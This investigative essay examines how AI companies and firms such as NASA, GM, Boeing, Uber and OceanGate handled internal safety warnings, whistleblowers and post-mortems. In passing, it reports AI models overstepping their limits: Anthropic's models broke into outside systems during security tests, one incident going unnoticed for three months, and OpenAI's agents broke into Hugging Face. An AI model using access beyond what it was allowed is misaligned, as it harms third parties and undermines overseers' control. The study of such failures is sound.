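| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Vague unease among expert testers | Outright rejection | OpenAI's post-mortem, which names no decision-maker |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | None | A rule that could defeat later complaints | A leaked document that Meta confirmed, without the discussion behind it |
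| Grok image tool, around January 2026 | Repeated and specific, according to former staff | Rejection, or managers not passing it on | Former employees and their documents, without xAI's side |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None before the test | Skipped review | A former employee's report, which Microsoft denied and then admitted |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025–26 | None | None known | Anthropic's own report |

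The Grok case has the strongest warning but some of the weakest evidence about who decided. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI admits that it weighed the testers' unease and launched anyway, but the unease was mild. None of the four cases has both a clear warning and a documented decision by a named person to ignore it.

Schedule pressure also affected other launches. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, according to AIWI. Testers said that in an earlier six-month test, they had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. With only a few days, they could not have warned about those capabilities. Senator Warren's office also quotes a former employee who called safety work at OpenAI "rushed and not very solid". These accounts are good evidence that testers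 were under pressure, but they do not identify a specific warning that OpenAI overrode because of it.

### How far to trust exhibits, leaks and post-mortems

In an invented example, a tester emails her boss on Monday that a chatbot will hurt children and must not ship. On Wednesday, engineers add a filter, and she replies that she is still uneasy but can accept it. The chatbot launches on Friday, and a child gets hurt.

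A plaintiff's lawyer would file Monday's email, which is real and which a court can usually rely on as proof that the company received a warning. But her job is to make the warning look as clear, and the company as callous, as possible. She has no reason to draw attention to Wednesday's reply or to file the tester's emails about ten other products that turned out fine. Exhibits therefore tend to make the danger look more obvious than it was. The company can correct this by filing the rest of the exchange, although it may prefer to keep the whole file sealed.

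New Mexico has filed internal Meta messages in its case against the company, and they call for the same caution because the state chose which ones to file. A complaint calls for more caution than an exhibit, because it may include only a fragment of a document or none. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for example, describe what OpenAI's investigators concluded, but the public cannot check their description against the rest of the file.

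A leak in the invented case would probably come from the tester or one of her friends. She might honestly remember that she warned the company and it launched anyway, but she may not know that her boss took the problem to the chief executive, or what the lawyers said about it. People who agreed with the decision seldom call a reporter, so leaks tend to give the losing side's view and leave out management's reasons. Several sources who tell the same story help to rule out fabrication, but if they all worked on the same team, they may have missed the same things.

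A company might admit in its post-mortem that its "review process did not fully capture emerging risks". Even if this is true, it presents a person's decision as a fault in a process and makes the warning sound weaker than it was. OpenAI's post-mortem does some of this. OpenAI writes near the start that it "didn't catch this before launch", but mentions only much further down that some testers had noticed something wrong. Post-mortems also tend to cover failures that the public has already seen, as OpenAI's did, so a company can write honest ones and still not disclose its other failures.

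Each kind of source is most believable when it hurts the side that produced it. Microsoft's admission about India is better evidence than its denial, and shows that a leaker can be right when the company's official statement is false. Anthropic's disclosure of the missing filters is fairly credible for the same reason, since outsiders had little chance of discovering the gap. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a ranking of companies by the failures they disclosed could easily put the most candid one last.

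Even candid companies decide what to leave out of their own reports. Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents to review a draft of its risk report. According to The Next Web, the model's review described the section it covered as largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that it described as among the most informative. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but kept the incident secret.

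Outside reviewers can help if they see more than the company's own text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same section, which covers harm that misaligned models might cause, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find a bad argument in it, but they have little chance of finding an email that the company left out.

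Follow-up questions from people with some authority can reveal more. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, the office of US Representative Casar questioned the company. The office then pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic had begun reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, which suggests that it might not have looked when it did without that disclosure.

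## What whistleblowers, resigning staff and surveys report

Staff who speak publicly can say what they warned about, whom they told and what answer they got. Companies rarely disclose this. But these accounts give one side of a dispute and come from a small and unusual group of people.

### Six named whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which summarized the leaks about Meta and xAI, found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies. It has published 22 of them, including six in which the whistleblowers used their own names. The other 16 are anonymous.

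| Person and company | Concern | First channel | What changed, according to AIWI | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Internal | Google ended the project | Resigned |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocking her research on the risks of language models | Internal | Google restructured its AI ethics work | Pushed out |
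| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Poor safety precautions and the Autopilot driving feature | Internal | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles | Won two court cases and about £10,000, but has no job |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Algorithms that spread harmful content | Regulators and the public | New EU and UK laws, more scrutiny | Left the company |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Neglect of safety, restrictive exit contracts | The public | OpenAI dropped the contract terms | Runs a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project |
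| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an image generator | Internal | Microsoft blocked some prompts | Still works at Microsoft |

Four of the six went to their own company first. Similarly, three-quarters of the larger group who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, had first tried to raise the problem internally, according to the SEC's 2021 report to Congress.

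AIWI also reports that all six cases had an impact on the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a well-known whistleblower has almost by definition brought some scrutiny. For Haugen, AIWI lists new laws and scrutiny but no change by Facebook itself. Three of the six cases meet a stricter test, that the company changed, recalled or withdrew a product. In two of those, Poulson's and Krupski's, AIWI says only that the whistleblower contributed to the result.

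Six cases would be too few even if AIWI had picked them at random. If only 60% of whistleblowers had any effect, all six in a random sample would have had an effect about one time in 20. But AIWI searched for known cases, and a case often becomes known because something came of it. An engineer who complained, got nowhere and went back to work would probably not be among the 70. AIWI also asked the whistleblowers to review what it wrote about them, but did not contact the companies.

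AIWI says that outcomes for the whistleblowers were "not universally negative", and three of the six founded organizations. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which covers 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, finds that whistleblowing harmed the person's career prospects in 43–57% of its cases. In four cases, the whistleblower received death threats. All 30 cases are publicly known, so the study can't show how people fare when nobody outside the company hears of their complaint.

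### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, and found that harmless prompts could produce violent or sexual images. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, prompts about abortion rights tended to produce demons and monsters, and prompts about car accidents produced sexualized women.

He told his managers. They replied that Copilot Designer was based on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, so he should tell OpenAI. He did, and got no answer. He then posted a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to take the product off the market until it had better safeguards. His managers told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the letter taken down. He removed it on the understanding that someone would explain why, but AIWI says nobody did, although he kept asking.

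Jones next wrote to US senators and met Senate staff. On March 6, 2024, he sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, and to Microsoft's board, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). He said Microsoft had dismissed his recommendation to withdraw the tool or add safeguards such as an age restriction.

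Microsoft responded that employees should use its internal channels before going public. Jones said he had done so. He had filed a report through "Report It Now", and the people who received it told him it was outside their remit, referred him to OpenAI's website and closed the case. Microsoft and OpenAI both say they investigated his concern immediately and found nothing wrong with their safeguards. Both accounts could be true if someone investigated but never told Jones.

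Jones's managers at Microsoft probably made a mistake when they sent him to OpenAI with his warning. Jones said that ChatGPT, which used the same DALL-E 3 model, did not produce the same harmful images because it had different safeguards. If so, Microsoft could have fixed the problem itself. Whoever at Microsoft later rejected his recommendation remains unnamed.

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. After CNBC reproduced some of the images, some users found that similar prompts no longer worked, and OpenAI said it had added its own safeguards. After fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, Microsoft also announced that it was blocking certain prompts. That scandal may have prompted the improvements as much as Jones did. OpenAI later thanked him publicly for finding a different flaw.

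### OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement promising never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so the public learned of it only through someone who had refused to sign.

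That person was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 and disclosed in May that he had risked about 85% of his family's net worth by not signing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, based on press estimates.

On May 17, the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Sam Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the equity provision, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including him, had signed off on it. OpenAI told former staff that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from it, unless the clause also bound OpenAI. More than 500 people may have signed, according to an online post that AIWI cites. Five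 have publicly confirmed their release, though others may have been released without saying so publicly.

On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism and not retaliate against people who disclose risks.

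Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained at the time that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in The New York Times was that some employees thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before testing it properly. He was apparently referring to the test in India, which Microsoft first denied and later admitted. Platformer's explanation for the lack of detail was that other agreements still restricted what the signatories could say. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

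In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which cites The Washington Post. They alleged that the agreements could penalize staff for raising concerns with federal regulators and made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures (reports that the law shields from retaliation) and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

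The OpenAI complainants had an easier case to prove than Jones, who had to persuade people that a product was dangerous. They said that the contracts broke existing law, which the SEC could check by reading them. Even so, no SEC action on the complaint is publicly known. OpenAI had already dropped the non-disparagement terms in May, after the press coverage, so the complaint can't have caused that change. Five senators wrote to Altman after the complaint, and OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October and revised it in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

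Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they can say.

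### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, and they point out that almost nobody in her position could prove it.

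OpenAI fired three more safety researchers on October 1, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that AIWI's founder co-wrote, reports these details. The dispute is about sharing information, so it is weak evidence that anyone overrode a warning, but the firings may well make colleagues hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

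Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build this technology. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave.

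*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as intended), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

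A better reporting channel would not have helped Coxon, because his warning reached the chief executive, who mostly agreed with it and carried on. His warning was also hard to translate into a decision about any one product. When Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw an image generator, anyone could see whether it did. Coxon objected to the race itself, which companies can say they can't end alone. His resignation is good evidence that people close to the work think the danger is serious, but it does not identify an unsafe launch that somebody approved over an objection.

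David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and announced his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. His complaint is about how OpenAI decides on launches in general. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and fixing problems as they appear "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures.

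### Surveys of staff

Surveys could reach people who never go public, but the existing ones are poor. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity.

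The question covers much more than safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy score would count toward the 82%. "AI workers" is also a loose category, and without knowing how many people answered and how Movchan found them, readers can't tell whether the figure applies to the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

AIWI, a whistleblower charity, has asked employees and contractors of the leading AI companies about reporting channels. *AI Companies* says that a large share of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using the official channels. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it recruited them, and people who trust their employer have less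 reason to talk to a whistleblower charity. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI says it has an "okay" impression of at least one company's system.

AIWI and Coventry University are running what may be a better survey. It is anonymous, is for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate what staff report. To keep outsiders out, it includes trivia that only employees should know. But participation is voluntary, and the most frightened employees may stay away. The survey page won't reassure them, because it says no metadata will be collected and then says that AIWI monitors "metadata on survey completion".

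Some of their caution is reasonable. AIWI's anonymous cases include a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to look for the sources of leaks. When AIWI asked companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

Two studies from outside the AI companies suggest that managers can easily misjudge how freely staff speak. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at businesses that use AI. Three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior internally, while 90% of executives thought staff were comfortable raising concerns. Favorable survey answers can also mislead. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) covers 44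 sessions at a consulting firm in which employees completed a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20–41% of sessions, depending on what counted as favorable, an employee rated a theme favorably and then raised a substantial concern about it.

### Staff who stayed and got their way

A whistleblower is a good witness to what she reported, when, and what answer she got, especially if she kept the emails. Like the leakers, she usually knows less about management's reasons, and she can't say how often other people's warnings succeed. A tester whose boss agrees to delay a launch has no reason to resign, call a reporter or write to a regulator, so her case doesn't appear in AIWI's collection.

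*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who stayed at OpenAI and say they helped push the company from resisting regulation toward supporting some of it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, so the researchers may be overestimating their influence.

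These successes concerned lobbying, and they were won by scientists whose skills are scarce, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A reviewer who reads flagged chats has no comparable leverage. She might still persuade her manager in the course of routine work, but nobody outside the company would hear about it.

The missing cases also make it hard to compare companies. Suppose staff at each of two companies give 100 warnings a year. The first company overrides 10, and five of the employees who gave those warnings go public. The second overrides 60, but only three employees go public because the others are afraid of breaching their contracts. Counting whistleblowers would make the second company look safer. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse decisions, staff who are more willing to speak out, or more interest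 from reporters.

Companies could supply the missing numbers by publishing how many concerns staff raised and what happened as a result. None of the six AI companies that AIWI tracks does this, but AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

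## Inquiries into ignored warnings in other industries

In the AI cases above, nobody who rejected a warning has explained the decision under oath. Accident investigators in other industries have sometimes obtained sworn explanations, along with memos written before the decisions.

A presidential commission questioned the managers behind the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger. General Motors (GM) hired a law firm to find out why the company took a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. Congressional staff investigated Boeing's 737 MAX, and the US Coast Guard investigated the Titan submersible. In a fifth case, a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, the press made the warning public, and the evidence about it is thinner.

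### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, with seven people aboard (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). A joint in its right-hand booster rocket had failed. Two rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed each joint. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, said that sealing the joint with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

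On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch time was forecast to be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier shuttle flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had blown past the rings on that flight than on any other. In a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the rest of the evening from testimony. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under that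 rule. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30.

During the break, Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said that management had to decide. He told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund had presented the recommendation against launching, but he and three other managers now reversed it. When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

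The warning went no further up NASA's chain of command. Reinartz testified that he chose not to take it to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone at about 11:30 that night about the booster recovery ships and, briefly, about ice on the launch pad, but he did not mention Thiokol's objections. He thought the O-rings were an issue for his own level of management and that his level had resolved it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

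The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director said the same about himself, though he had an obvious reason to say so after seven deaths. The Commission also found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "at the urging of Marshall and contrary to the views of its engineers" to please a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

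The engineers had a better case than they managed to present. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also blown past a ring at 75°F. That comparison included only flights with damage, which had happened at a wide range of temperatures. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage. O-rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The Commission chose its cutoff after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but Thiokol and NASA already had all the data on the night of the call.

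### General Motors' ignition switch

More than a dozen people died because the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM's staff reported the ignition switch fault early. A GM timeline on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists an October 2004 problem report that the key "may turn while driving". GM closed the report without action on the grounds that the part met requirements. But Anton Valukas, the lawyer whose firm GM hired, found that the switch was far below GM's own specification. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told senators that one engineer had approved it and that the people investigating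 the Cobalt did not find out until 2013.

GM engineers took possible fixes to two committees. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a March 2005 presentation that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. A lawmaker at a U.S. House hearing quoted GM as saying it turned down the fixes because none was "an acceptable business case". Instead, GM had dealers tell customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

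In 2006, the GM engineer who had approved the Cobalt's ignition switch authorized a stronger one but kept the old part number. He later told investigators that he had never changed the switch, and they could not understand why newer Cobalts had a different accident record. In 2011, GM's outside lawyers warned that the company might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem alone for so long. In 2013, an expert working for a victim's family took two switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

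In his report on GM's faulty ignition switch, Valukas wrote that "no single person owned any decision" (quoted in WSWS, 2014), and committees rarely kept minutes. Staff used the term "GM nod" for meetings where everyone agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

Valukas's firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected 41 million documents, but GM paid for the work. His conclusion that nobody owned the failure also suited GM's leaders, because it meant they weren't responsible either. At a hearing in June 2014, Representative Diana DeGette complained that he had not identified anyone in high leadership as responsible, and called it alarming that top executives might not have known. The chairman, Tim Murphy, said Valukas's report did not answer whether GM's lawyers had knowingly withheld information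 in earlier lawsuits (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016)).

### Boeing, Uber and OceanGate

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software system called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input. It relied on a single sensor, which failed on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had concluded that the condition could be "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) reports that one employee wrote to another that November, "The reaction time was long".

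That warning apparently stopped somewhere in the design process. Congressional investigators found that Boeing was under production pressure and relied on faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond (Business Jet Traveler). They also found that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020). The majority party's staff wrote the report (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020), so its harsher judgments may be partly political. The test result is harder to dispute, but it came six years before a crash and did not amount to a recommendation to stop.

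On March 13, 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to the unit's head and other executives and lawyers (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses (Computing, *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*) and that some backup drivers behaved badly. He recommended that Uber put a second operator back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

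Five days later, an Uber test car with one backup driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The driver may have been watching a television show (Gizmodo Australia), and a second operator might have noticed. But Uber had only five days to act on the complaints, and the email alone does not show that anyone rejected them. The earlier decision to remove the second operator from the cars was probably more important.

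David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told the chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the Titan submersible was not safe. Lochridge lost his job, and OceanGate sued him. He later testified that it was "inevitable something was going to happen", according to Michigan Public (2025). The Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing Rush, who was piloting it, and four others.

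The Coast Guard concluded that the disaster was preventable and that OceanGate's leaders had dismissed safety concerns and intimidated staff who raised them (DredgeWire's *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings* (2025)). The submersible had a system that monitored the hull for signs of failure. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rush set all its alert thresholds himself, which let him decide in advance what would trigger a warning, and that he refused to install an audible alarm.

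### Did managers stop seeing the danger, or accept it?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch decision in a book published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Her explanation, the "normalization of deviance", is that repeated small exceptions come to look safe, even when nobody lies or breaks a rule. Engineers find something unexpected, examine it and decide that it is acceptable. When nothing bad happens, they judge the next, slightly larger exception against that one instead of the original standard.

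A less charitable explanation is that managers knew about the danger and accepted it because a delay would have cost too much. The difference can matter in court because bad faith requires knowing disregard of a duty, and someone who has honestly stopped seeing a danger may only be careless.

Challenger's history fits Vaughan's explanation well. The designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one by 0.053 inches. By 1984, Marshall was calling such erosion "acceptable", because its analysts predicted at most 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test. That left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required NASA to deal with the problem before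 each flight, and then waived it for every later flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, with NASA lowering its standards "because we got away with it last time".

But some managers received explicit warnings. Boisjoly wrote to Lund in July 1985 that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". Lund set up a task force in August and wrote that a leak at any of the joints "would be catastrophic". In October, another engineer began a report on the task force's delays with the word "HELP!" Thiokol kept supplying boosters throughout. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission as believing that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, which is consistent with both explanations.

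Normalization seems to explain NASA's side of the call better than a deliberate trade-off does. Mulloy had 24 successful flights behind him and gave technical reasons that he apparently believed. Thiokol's reversal looks more like a trade-off, because Lund changed his recommendation within half an hour of hearing that his customer disliked it. Someone did give him new evidence during the break, that badly cut rings had still sealed in tests, but it didn't address his concern about cold rings.

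The evidence on the other four cases is more mixed.

| Case | Facts that fit normalization of deviance | Facts that fit a knowing trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| GM | Engineers treated stalling as an inconvenience for years | GM turned down fixes because of their cost |
| Boeing | Little, since one bad test is not a series of exceptions | Production pressure |
| Uber | Damaged cars and near misses were routine | One operator costs less than two |
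| OceanGate | The company did not investigate anomalies from earlier dives, according to PortNews | Rush heard the warning, and the man who gave it lost his job |

GM's case is the hardest to classify. Valukas found that the engineers knew the cars stalled but, in 2004 and 2005, did not understand that the airbags would then fail. On this view, they thought they were weighing money against a nuisance, not against lives. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that cost "would have been immaterial" if GM had classified the problem correctly.

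Two facts make it harder to believe that GM's staff thought stalling was harmless. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected in a letter to Valukas that GM's own recall committees had approved a recall of two other models in May 2004 because of stalling alone. The committees agreed only after a long fight with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but GM had still officially called stalling a safety defect months before its engineers decided otherwise about the Cobalt. GM's staff also removed the word "stall" from a bulletin about the Cobalt, partly because it might attract NHTSA's attention. They would have had less reason to avoid the word if they had been sure that stalling was harmless. Some of them probably suspected a safety problem and preferred not to find out.

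Rush seems to be the clearest example of a manager who went ahead after a direct warning. But he was aboard when the hull failed, and few people knowingly give up their lives to save money, so he had probably convinced himself that Lochridge was wrong. An executive can sincerely believe a warning is wrong even when he has all the information he needs to know it is right.

### How the warnings lost their force

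Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, whereas at an ordinary readiness review NASA expected a contractor to prove that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he had not noticed the change until days afterwards. As a result, missing data counted in favor of launching. Feynman pointed out in the hearing that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because most of the seals didn't. The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update felt "slightly off" had a similar problem, since they had only an impression to weigh against good test results.

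Warnings can also go unanswered because nobody is responsible for them, as happened at GM when a warning passed from committee to committee. A NASA engineer wrote in a January 1978 memo that the joints needed better sealing to prevent "catastrophic failure". He got no response and sent a stronger memo a year later, but the Rogers Commission could find no reply to that one either. The Commission also found that NASA's safety staff had no part in the final decision because nobody thought to invite them to the call. Shane Jones had the same problem at Microsoft when his managers told him to take a complaint about Microsoft's product to OpenAI.

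Warnings often became milder as they moved up the management chain. In early 1985, Thiokol noted in an 18-page analysis of the coldest flight so far that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature and described the risk as acceptable. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the weather and that the matter was settled. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

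GM taught its staff to call a problem an "issue, condition, matter" and to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. Such advice can protect a company from careless emails that could be used against it in a lawsuit, but it also makes serious reports hard to distinguish from trivial ones. In 2009, one of Mary Barra's predecessors as chief executive saw a presentation that discussed engine stalling only in terms of cutting warranty costs. It did not mention airbags, accidents or deaths (CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014)).

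Retaliation is well documented only at OceanGate, where the Coast Guard found that managers had repeatedly dismissed or threatened staff who questioned safety. At GM, a few employees told Valukas's team that they feared retaliation, and others were reluctant to raise concerns that might delay a new car. Thiokol's engineers argued openly with their bosses and with NASA but were overruled. Boisjoly even said that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. Protecting staff who speak up is worthwhile, but it would not have prevented the Challenger disaster.

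### The launch that NASA did call off

NASA had planned to launch Challenger a day earlier, on January 27, but its managers called off the launch at 12:36 that afternoon because of high crosswinds. The shuttle and the reasons to hurry were the same as on the next day, and the organization was largely the same.

The wind warning had several advantages over the O-ring warning. Anyone could measure the wind, so no manager had to trust an engineer's judgment about it. The people who heard about it had the authority to stop the launch, and waiting delayed it by one day. Thiokol's recommendation could have meant a delay of months, if Mulloy was right about April. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested a much shorter delay, until noon or the afternoon. Reinartz did not take even that as a recommendation to delay, although his deputy did.

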